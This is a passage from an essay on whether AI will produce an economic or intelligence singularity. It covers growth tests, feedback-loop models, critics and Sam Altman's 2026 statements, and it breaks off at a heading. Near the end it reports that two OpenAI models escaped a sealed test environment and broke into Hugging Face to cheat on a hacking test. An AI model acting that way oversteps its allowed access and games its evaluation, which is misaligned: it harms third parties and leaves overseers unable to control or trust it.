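Nordhaus first examined consumer spending. If consumers spend a rising share of their money on whatever is becoming cheaper, fast-improving industries make up more of the economy and total growth speeds up. He compared changes in prices and spending across 89 kinds of American consumption since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on information technology rose as its price fell, but its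 six categories showed no consistent statistical pattern. Even a favourable result could not have shown a singularity, because a shift in spending can at most raise total growth to the rate of the fastest-growing industry.

The six other tests concern production.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | American data | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour with an elasticity above one | Earlier studies and recent estimates | Ambiguous: close to one | None |
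| Productivity growth rises | Productivity by decade, 1890 to 2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year after 2000 | None |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Income shares, 1948 to 2015 | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Capital and output since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | None |
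| Information technology and intellectual property make up a rising share of capital | Value of private assets, 1960 to 2012 | Positive, though the share of computers had recently fallen | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity surges in other industries, if statistics miss the improvement in computers | Productivity outside information technology, to 2014 | Negative | None |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The productivity result is the hardest for enthusiasts to explain away. The last test also addresses the common complaint that official statistics overlook the digital economy. If computers had been improving much faster than the figures show, the industries that use them should have shown unexplained productivity gains, but they did not.

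The projected dates are much less reliable. For the income share, Nordhaus extended the recent trend until capital received 80 per cent of all income, the level it reaches in his simulation when growth passes 20 per cent. But the singularity in his model is an acceleration, so if the model is right, a steady trend probably gives too late a date. If the share is rising for another reason, the projection has nothing to do with a singularity. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement error as possible explanations for part of the rise.

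### The same signs in 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson's group at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has revived the tests and updates them every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present" in the results for 1 July 2026.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six production tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two because the data are hard to obtain, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could rise or fall. If output equals AK, where K is capital, the ratio is 1/A, which falls as machines improve. Nordhaus had expected the ratio to rise, so his negative result on this test is weaker evidence against a singularity than it seemed.

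The lab then added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to twelve indicators. It estimates how far each one could plausibly have drifted from its earlier level by chance. It counts a value in the top fifth of that range as mild evidence and one in the top twentieth as strong evidence.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
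| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of how far capital dominates supply chains; energy consumption |

Six of the twelve indicators point towards transformation and none point against it. That is more than would be expected by chance if the indicators were independent, but they overlap a good deal. The lab also compares each figure with its 2010 level, so an indicator can count as strong evidence merely by continuing an old upward trend, as both of the strong indicators did. The indicators closest to the definition, growth in output and productivity, had not moved.

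The two supply-chain measures are the most interesting for anyone who wants a definite condition. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that pays for capital instead of labour, traced back through all the product's suppliers. At 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no human work anywhere in the chain. An industry could reach that state, and accountants could recognise it. The figure for electronics is flat or slightly falling.

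In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had risen by roughly 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double the average of the previous decade, and saw signs that AI was finally contributing (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* instead attributes the rise to companies letting go of surplus workers, whom they had kept through 2020 and 2021 in expectation of a recovery in demand that was slow to arrive. The pattern across industries fits this explanation better than a gain from technology, though it doesn't rule out some effect from AI. Even if Brynjolfsson is right about the cause, 2.7 per cent is far below 20 per cent.

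In 2001, Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would lift economic growth above 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checked this forecast against American data from 2002 to 2024 and found only two years above that rate, 2004 and 2021, the second a rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil later explained the shortfall by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products, since a smartphone far more powerful than a 1960s mainframe counts for only a few hundred dollars. He has a point about the benefit to users. But if AI transformed life mainly through products that are nearly free, the change would not be an economic singularity, because measured output would hardly reflect it.

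### Jones and the last weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter, has since tried to quantify bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones still thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

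In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide the economy into tasks. Within each task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so every task is essential. If all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task.

This separates two questions that a single elasticity between capital and labour combines: how easily one task substitutes for another, and whether machines can do each task. Machines can take over tasks one by one, no matter how poorly the tasks substitute for one another. Past estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour therefore cannot show how far automation will go.

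The paper estimates that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers went on improving as they actually did, 87 per cent of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared, by its calculation. Most of the gain came from using better machines on more tasks, and improving machines on a fixed set of tasks added little. The paper relies on ChatGPT's answers for which tasks companies automated in which year, a step it calls "heroic". The exact percentage therefore deserves little trust, but the conclusion is what one would expect if tasks are essential.

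They then simulated a future in which both production and research are automated. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least fifty years. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

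So weak links delay an explosion in this model but do not prevent it. The length of the delay depends on poorly known numbers and has varied with the draft and the scenario. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarising an earlier draft, put it at 75 years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The "infinite income" of 2060 is a Type II singularity, so the model describes very fast growth in the 2050s but cannot describe the economy from 2060 onwards.

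### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth *explosive* if it is about ten times faster than today's, or around 30 per cent a year for the world. Jones and Tonetti list several works that take the possibility seriously, among them Trammell and Korinek's survey and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The central argument in this literature comes from ordinary growth theory:

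1. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, because the new ones can do what the old ones did.
2. Ideas are different, since any number of people can use the same one. Doubling the ideas as well therefore more than doubles output.
3. Richer economies can buy more machines and more research, but they do not automatically produce more people.
4. If AI can do what workers do, an economy can turn its output into additional labour. Everything that production needs can then grow with production, and each round of growth makes the next one faster.

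The third step, the broken loop Alexander described, explains why growth has been steady for so long. The fourth step needs AI that can replace people across the whole economy, including in physical work, and a bottleneck anywhere would weaken it. So Jones accepts the argument's logic but disputes how soon its premise will be true.

One reply is that innovation may create new tasks for people as fast as machines take over old ones, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have proposed. Nordhaus thought superintelligent machines would be different because finding ways to automate a task is itself a task, and once machines did it better than people, automation could outpace the creation of new work. He also doubted that energy would be an insurmountable limit, since the energy needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers.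 That is less reassuring for the rest of the economy because, as he notes elsewhere in the paper, digital output cannot replace food.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* adds an argument from ignorance. Growth has risen greatly over history, and economists do not fully understand why it then held steady for about 120 years, so it would be strange to rule out another rise because of that one period. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no date for such a rise and could apply in any century.

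### What each argument counts against

One objection to explosive growth listed in the same report is that the models predict infinite output in finite time. This is a reason to doubt the models' description of growth, but it doesn't rule out explosive growth itself. An economy could follow such a curve at 30 per cent a year for a decade and then leave it long before output became infinite, just as the world's population followed von Foerster's hyperbola for a while. Most of the other arguments can also be sorted by whether they count against the description or the growth.

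| Argument | Does it suggest that growth will not explode? | Does it suggest that "singularity" is the wrong description? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest | Yes, for as long as such tasks remain | No |
| Ideas become harder to find, or physical laws intervene | Yes, even with full automation | No |
| Demand for computing may not keep up with its falling price | Yes, if the elasticity is below one | No |
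| Productivity has not accelerated | Yes, for the near future | No |
| Output cannot be infinite | No | Yes, for a Type II explosion |
| Growth that merely keeps accelerating has no special date | No | Yes, for a Type I explosion |
| GDP leaves out free digital products | No | Yes, if the change happens mostly outside GDP |

Economists have argued mainly about the first column of answers. When they need a date, they replace the singularity with a growth threshold. Nordhaus chose 20 per cent a year, and others use 15 or 30. An accelerating economy would pass these thresholds at different times, perhaps years apart, but a claim that specifies its threshold can be checked against published figures.

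### Why the two camps still disagree

Even with a shared definition, forecasts differ widely. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces the economist Tom Cunningham's chart of forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Almost all the economists expected less than 3 per cent a year, while people in the AI industry expected much more, in some cases as much as 30 per cent.

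The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar gap in 2022, when it asked 89 people with excellent forecasting records and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median forecaster gave this a 5 per cent chance and the median AI expert 25 per cent. Participants then read one another's reasoning and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' was still 25 per cent. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to state the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but they did not converge either.

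These people were all asking the same question about the same number. The essay, which is sceptical of explosive growth, attributes their disagreement to arguments too weak to shift beliefs that people have formed over a lifetime. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, the growth rate heads for infinity under some assumptions and almost nothing changes under others, so readers can keep the opinion they started with. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) uses the same paper and traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

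The two explanations are compatible. Faster progress in AI does not by itself refute an economist who already assumes it, as Jones does. Evidence about the tasks that seem hardest to automate, such as physical work or deciding which research is worth doing, would test that economist's view, but there was not much of it until 2026.

A growth forecast can be tested sooner. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and thinks triple-digit growth is possible in about five years. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since the end of 2020 and calculated which growth rates would be surprising up to the end of 2027. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall well outside the range of ordinary fluctuations. A quarter at 5 per cent would not, so people could still interpret it as either an acceleration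 or an ordinary fluctuation.

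## Self-improving AI: when a feedback loop runs to infinity and when it does not

Most forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will take over AI research. I. J. Good described the resulting feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems that improve AI systems.

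Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but it does not establish how much better, how long each one takes to build, or when the process will happen. If every improvement is half the size of the one before, infinitely many of them add up to only twice the first, and intelligence levels off. If every machine takes a year to build, intelligence may rise without limit, but it is still finite in every year.

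### Doublings that add up to four years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a numerical example of the loop, which the philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers at regular intervals. Suppose that AI programs running on those computers take over the engineers' work. Each doubling makes the programs twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the later ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), after which computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

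The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the loop could reach infinity with a much weaker speed-up. Suppose the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on through the square numbers. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. But if the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the rounds last 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … years. That total grows without limit, so there is no date by which the machines would have finished every round. The first million rounds would take about 29 years.

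### The standard equation and the estimates of 2026

Researchers usually replace the separate generations with a smooth curve,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a positive constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. This is the knowledge equation from Sandberg's survey in different letters. As before, growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and slower than that if r is lower, while any r above 1 takes capability to infinity at a finite date.

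The most prominent recent attempt to estimate r is by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from an equation that economists use for innovation,

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers on the same computers, so the authors assume that E grows in proportion to A. The equation then has the standard form, with r = 1 + λ − β, and growth runs to infinity if λ is larger than β.

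The automated workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a working day. If AI systems became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI alone would have the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

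Averaging earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and within about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

If the same pattern of doublings continues, their number becomes infinite after 19 months, less than two months later. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year. That warning also applies to the tenfold speed-up, because software would by then be about five hundred times better than at the start.

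The estimate of r is also uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although the authors expect people in larger groups to duplicate work. Companies were also adding computers during the years the data cover, so the estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion, though a lower λ would probably come with a lower β, since both are fitted to the same data. An explosion requires the ratio λ/β to exceed 1. Its 90 per cent intervals in the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

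Computing power might also limit the loop. If researchers need ever larger experiments to learn what works in ever larger models, the little data available suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. But researchers may not need such large experiments, since they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations, including one in Sandberg's survey, allow faster-than-exponential growth without this result. Ord suggests how AI research might follow such an equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

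If the number of researchers, A, starts at 2 and grows according to dA/dt = A log A, with time in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

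Few smooth equations behave like this, and duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of that narrow range. But AI companies take months to train and test a new model, so capability rises in steps rather than smoothly. Similarly, if a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

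Growth in steps gives a completely different result from smooth growth. The next table starts with capability A = 1 and uses a strong feedback, A². Capability grows smoothly in the middle column, while in the right-hand column each round takes a year and adds A² at the end.

| Time | Smooth growth | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1 |
| 11 months | 12 | 1 |
| 1 year | No value | 2 |
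| 2 years | No value | 6 |
| 3 years | No value | 42 |
| 4 years | No value | 1,806 |
| 5 years | No value | 3,263,442 |

If each round of improvement takes a year, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

### Why the rounds must keep getting shorter

For AI to reach infinity in steps, the *generation time*, which is the time one round of AI improving AI takes, has to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

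1. The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter stages.
2. The improvements add up without limit.

| | Generation times have a finite total | Generation times add up without limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvements add up without limit** | Capability is infinite at a finite date | Capability grows for ever but is always finite |
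| **Improvements have a finite total** | Capability reaches a finite level by a finite date | Capability approaches a finite level for ever |

Solomonoff's computers belong in the top left cell. A feedback loop can run to infinity in a finite time even if each round adds only 1, as long as infinitely many rounds fit into that time. If only finitely many rounds fit, the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

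Two of Ord's examples show that a singularity has little to do with speed as people would experience it. We can assume that the first round takes a year in both.

In one example, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years, and each multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up without limit.

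In the other example, the generation time shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n. Capability does become infinite after about 101 years, but after a century it has risen by only about 500. A cautious person choosing between these worlds would prefer the one with the singularity.

A falling doubling time is therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. Doubling time falls if the rounds get shorter or if each round achieves more, but only shorter rounds can lead to infinite capability. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the third and so on, it would outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

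Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, hope to detect a runaway loop from data that companies already record, such as power use and benchmark scores. They test whether improvement rises more than proportionally with capability, that is, whether r is above 1. Ord's result limits what they could conclude, because measurements cover only a finite stretch of the curve, and whether it reaches infinity depends on the rest. The test could still reveal an acceleration, which an operator would need to know about when deciding whether to slow a system down.

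### Phases that end in a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its *scaffold* (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but such changes would soon stop helping without a better model underneath. A better way of training models takes months to try out, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but each would probably still have some minimum.

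If every round improves capability by a fixed percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases.

| Phase | Generation time | Growth of capability |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Steady | Exponential |
| AI takes over more and more of it | Falling | Faster than exponential |
| AI does all of it as fast as it can | At its minimum | Exponential again, but much faster |
| Capability nears its ceiling | At its minimum | Slows down and levels off |

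The ceiling might come from the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict chaotic events. It might also be far lower, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits, and some AI systems might stall before reaching any of them. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and an explosion would not necessarily end close to omniscience.

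On this account, the standard equation could describe the second phase well, and even explain it, but fail completely afterwards. No date in the sequence is a singularity. Only the plateau could last, and its height can't be calculated from the equation with r above 1.

### Infinities that come from the choice of measure

Some infinities in physics result only from how something is measured. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contains one infinity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes the infinity at the horizon, which they call a *coordinate singularity*. The infinity at the centre remains in all coordinates and is called an *essential singularity*. Ord applies the same distinction to measures of AI.

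His example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system does 90 per cent of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by the failure rate.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
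| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

After t months, the right-hand column equals 100/(10 − t), which is von Foerster's population hyperbola with K = 100 and k = 1. In both cases the reciprocal falls in a straight line to zero. No population has a reciprocal of zero, but a failure rate can be zero, which means that the system makes no mistakes. The middle column therefore describes a definite state of the world in month 10.

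Changing the measure removes the infinity only if the new measure has a maximum, as the percentage of correct answers does. Taking the logarithm does not remove it, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Chan and colleagues put the original doubling time at roughly seven months, so growth has been faster than exponential on this measure.

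The time horizon behaves much like a mean time between failures. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a horizon of one hour would mean a 50 per cent chance of failure per hour, and a horizon of 27 hours would mean a 2.5 per cent chance. The horizon would become infinite if that chance reached zero.

Such a model could do the kind of tasks METR tests at any length, which would transform much office work. But an infinite horizon would not be infinite intelligence. As Ord points out, the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing. He also mentions that the tasks in the version of the test he discusses took people at most 16 hours, too short to measure longer horizons. METR's newer tasks have eased that practical problem.

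The same difficulty affects the measure that Jafari and colleagues recommend. They define capability by the logarithm of the ratio between an AI system's error rates on a set of benchmarks and the lowest rates any system could achieve. If they have the lowest rates right, a system that reaches them has a finite score that nothing can exceed. The main kind of singularity they describe, in which capability becomes infinite, is therefore impossible on this scale. Their second kind, in which capability stays finite but its rate of change becomes infinite, remains possible.

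Progress on a narrow measure can also be much faster than progress in other areas. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, challenges the assumption that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI automates AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI companies once sought general intelligence but now concentrate on coding and AI research. If that is right, a feedback loop could produce spectacular results in those two fields and much less elsewhere.

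### When the date itself is random

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth growth in Chan and colleagues' equation with separate improvements that arrive at random moments. Each improvement multiplies capability, and the better the software already is, the sooner the next improvement tends to come. Despite the randomness, capability is certain to become infinite if λ is larger than β, and otherwise it never does. When it does, the date varies between simulated histories, so the model gives a probability distribution over dates instead of a single day.

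In one of the paper's numerical cases, each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The singularity then arrives after 19 months on average, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes within 9.7 months and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 31.9. The paper stresses that this case is only illustrative, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement in AI research is. If progress came in many small improvements, the range of likely dates would be much narrower.

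Even if forecasters knew every constant in the model, their error in predicting the date of the singularity would stay proportional to the expected wait. The standard deviation is 7 months when the expected wait is 19 months, and 7 days when it is 19 days. The error shrinks as the date approaches, but so does the time left to use the forecast.

Observers would also find it hard to tell that the acceleration had started. Li and colleagues imagine someone who sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating in this particular way. If each improvement doubles capability, this person needs to see nine of them to keep the chance of error below 5 per cent. By then about 17 months have passed on average, and the singularity is less than two months away. Real observers see product launches and research papers, so they would probably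 do worse unless they had evidence that the model leaves out.

The paper also covers a version without randomness, in which an improvement speeds up research only after a fixed delay, such as the time a company needs to train and release a model. Any fixed delay, even a very short one, keeps capability from becoming infinite, as long as all of the feedback is subject to it. This agrees with Ord's result and, like it, offers little reassurance, because capability can still grow very fast. With a three-month delay and the estimates from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability would rise from a thousand times today's level to a trillion times today's level in about 13 months.

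### Doubts about the growth

These results describe what would happen if the feedback were strong enough. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that supporters of the singularity hypothesis have given too little reason to expect feedback that strong. As he defines it, the hypothesis is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, causing a discontinuity in human history. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead. Good ideas become harder to find, so chip makers needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Slow tasks hold back overall progress even when other tasks speed up, and hardware runs into physical limits. Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing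 power, because exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains, for example in chess.

The point about ideas is correct, but it cannot settle whether growth explodes, because the equation already includes it as β. An explosion needs λ to be larger than β, which the estimates suggest but do not establish. Physical limits mean that growth must end, but if those limits are high, it could speed up for a long time first.

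Chess is weaker evidence than it seems for Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows slowly. Players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ord notes that a steady rise in ratings could therefore equally count as exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The same problem weakens any prediction that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent than people, since nobody has a scale that gives that number a meaning.

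The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a more empirical case in September 2026, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's arguments. According to data from OpenAI, AI could automate only short stretches of the research process. Naam argued that, because of diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

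Later evidence has weakened the last of these arguments. METR has found that time horizons are doubling faster than before. The speed-up at Anthropic also counts against Naam. METR attributes it mostly to AI and has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The claim about short stretches of research was fair, but the stretches are getting longer. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

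Naam's argument about resources is harder to answer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it has cost more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, similarly predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that friction will grow with it, because adding more agents and computers to a problem leads to more waste and repetition. The essay revives Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one more difficult.

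The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that people could have said much the same about mathematics. AI models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, and Patel thinks AI research has the features that made this possible. Researchers can check whether a change to a model works, so AI systems can practise on thousands of examples, and someone persistent enough could combine many useful ideas that nobody has yet put together. The comparison is a good reason to expect AI to become excellent at research. But a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a large training run can take three months or more, so generation times may not fall as fast as they did in mathematics.

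### Whether safety depends on an explosion

Almost every AI safety discussion Smith comes across is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI progress to prevent an explosion. He now doubts that this is the right discussion and suggests that an explosion may be "the wrong frame".

The mathematics supports him on the singularity, but proving that AI could never reach one would not show that AI was safe. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. Li and colleagues construct a case in which developers move so much AI labour from improving capability to overseeing it that the singularity disappears and capability grows only exponentially. Oversight still falls further and further behind, even though almost all the labour eventually goes into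 it.

But the feedback loop and its speed deserve attention even if nothing becomes infinite. As people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the skill to notice what has gone wrong, and a system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors. Chan and colleagues add that AI would speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. For example, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave no time to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

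Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their software improves, partly to detect the start of an explosion. They admit that nobody has yet precisely defined such an explosion. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, since these would show whether the rounds were still getting shorter.

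## The claim of 2026 that the singularity has already begun

Before any generation times had been reported, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test.

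Altman said "This is the moment", but also "Any one moment is not the tipping point". The two remarks are compatible if the singularity is a long period with no sharp beginning, but he doesn't say in either what distinguishes this period from others. Journalists have defined it differently. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* describes a point at which people can no longer keep up with that improvement. According to Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, machine intelligence has to exceed our own, and we have to be unable to predict or direct it. AI could be able to improve itself for years before it met either of the other two definitions.

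### From "past the event horizon" to "on the eve"

Altman (2025) had explained his view at greater length a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon. He thought the hardest scientific insights had already been found, and reported that some scientists felt two or three times more productive with AI. Most importantly, researchers could use AI to develop better AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that no AI system was rewriting its own code entirely by itself. Systems that could work out new insights arrived in 2026, as he had expected.

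The essay describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is Kelly's point about exponential growth, and it weakens the essay's opening claim that we have passed the event horizon, because no day on such a curve stands out as the day we passed it.

Altman could reply that he meant a point of no return, which doesn't have to be visible on the curve. A canoe drifting towards a waterfall passes a point beyond which nobody could paddle back, even if the current is no different there than a metre upstream. But then he would be claiming that people can no longer stop or slow AI development, and the essay does not argue for that.

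*The Gentle Singularity* argues that people adapt, so that "wonders become routine". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replying that people have found ways to ignore most of what the new systems can do, rather than getting used to them. If he is right, we can infer little from the public's calm about how much has changed.

By December 2026, Altman was speaking of the singularity as something still to come. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quotes him as saying on a podcast released on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". This is odd because he had said in 2025 that we were past the event horizon, and in July 2026 that we were in the singularity. He may have meant AI that helps researchers in the first two statements and AI that improves itself without them in the third, but he did not explain the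 change.

In the same interview, Altman called for common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also wanted to limit how much more intelligent than people AI becomes, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Such a limit makes sense only if people can still predict the future reasonably well and stop AI from making it unpredictable. Altman's proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that we are past the event horizon, whether "event horizon" means a limit on prediction or a point of no return.

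### Aaronson's test

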